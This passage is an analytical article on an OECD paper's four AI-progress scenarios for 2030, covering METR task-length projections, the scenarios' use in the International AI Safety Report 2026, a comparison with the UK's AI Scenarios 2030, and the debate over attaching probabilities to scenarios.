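The task lengths come from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In software engineering, the length of task that AI could manage had doubled about every seven months. In the stall scenario, it doubles once more and then stops growing. In the slowdown scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the intervals are 7, 9.1 and 11.8 months, and so on. In the continued progress scenario, the interval stays at seven months. In the fastest scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

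The paper calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027; at 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. At 10%, the intervals never total more than 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinitely long tasks in under six years. The paper avoids this by not projecting beyond one-month tasks, on the grounds that task length stops being a useful measure there.

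A month in the paper is 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. A 24-day task therefore means 576 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks for someone working 40 hours a week. This makes the tasks in the two faster scenarios much longer than they sound. But these lengths are for a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for most work. At an 80% success rate, the tasks would be five to ten times shorter.

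### Use in the International AI Safety Report

The OECD helped include the four scenarios in the future capabilities chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts. The chapter's shorter version omits the ratings and variants, and compares AI in the three faster scenarios to useful assistants, expert collaborators and human-level remote workers. The chapter uses the scenarios to show the wide range of possible outcomes, and concludes that governments need contingency plans for several of them.

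This brought the OECD paper a larger audience but did not independently confirm it, because members of the safety report's writing team had contributed to the paper and Bengio, the report's chair, was one of the nine interviewees.

### Comparison with the British scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates a set of scenarios that the office prepared in 2023. It scores six things from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, loss of jobs, and international cooperation. Hobbs and colleagues instead vary only what AI can do, and treat investment, policy and public opinion as possible causes.

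In 2023, the team started with five factors, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the internally inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For 2026, the office made job losses a separate factor, rewrote the scenarios and added a more hopeful one.

Equally capable AI can therefore lead to very different societies. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", capability scores 3, and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", cooperation scores 5 and job losses score 2. Allies agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In "Transformation Economy", cooperation scores 1 and job losses score 4. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. An employment ministry would learn more from comparing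 these two scenarios than from the OECD paper, which would rate them about the same.

The OECD scenarios are easier to check against events because they make separate claims about nine abilities and give task lengths. Unlike the British set, they also include one in which progress stalls. Even the lowest British capability score describes AI "substantially more capable" than that of 2026, and the slowdown in both of the slower British scenarios begins only after 2028.

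### The scenarios against results from 2026

In February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science. This already exceeded the stall scenario's limit of 4 hours for mid-2030. The limit was low partly because the paper gives two figures for the best system of 2025, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table, and bases its projection on the lower one. Doubling the higher figure would still give only about seven hours.

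The pace is faster than in *Progress Continues*, which assumes that the length doubles every seven months. The British office puts it at about 4 minutes in March 2024. Reaching 12 hours 23 months later means about seven and a half doublings, or one every three months. The office cautions that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability, and does not show that AI can work as independently on other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Projections from them may therefore exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

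There is less evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research, which the fastest scenario partly depends on. According to the safety report, AI agents outperformed people at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour tasks. Those tests also left out two things that slow real research: goals are often ambiguous, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is better.

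*Progress Stalls* can no longer happen as written, because the best systems are already well beyond those of 2025 at software tasks. Progress could still plateau at a higher level, and the authors mentioned that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then stop. These results don't test their assumptions about robots, social skills, learning after release or how well training in reasoning carries over to other kinds of work. The limits on electricity, chips and data that they expected around 2030 are also still ahead.

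### Planning without probabilities

Like the British authors, Hobbs and colleagues assign no likelihoods to their scenarios. They think the uncertainty is too great for accurate forecasts. Their experts' expectations for 2030 mostly fell within *Progress Slows* or *Progress Continues*, but all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Some considered superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even decades later.

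The main argument for not giving probabilities is that readers may think the odds are known when nobody knows them. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. An official who sees a 60% chance of steady progress may plan only for that. Without numbers, the same official has to ask whether a policy would work in every scenario, and may find one that does. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious AI accidents would be useful at any speed of progress. The chances also depend partly on what governments do, so a forecast could be out of date as soon as they act on it.

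But many policies cost money and pay off in only some futures. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, but only if progress accelerates. On average it is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. Officials cannot tell whether it is from a list of plausible scenarios, because the OECD paper states no threshold for "plausible", which could cover a chance of 2% as well as one of 40%. They will still make a guess, and if they do not write it down, nobody can challenge it or learn from its errors.

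Forecasters can at least attempt such estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. If those were the chances of acceleration in the example, the specialists would buy the safeguard and the superforecasters would not. The disagreement supports the OECD paper's caution about any single figure, but it also shows that a finance ministry's decision would be close and would depend on whose judgement it trusts. Hobbs and his colleagues could have asked their nine experts for ranges and published them beside the scenarios, without presenting any one number as the OECD's forecast.
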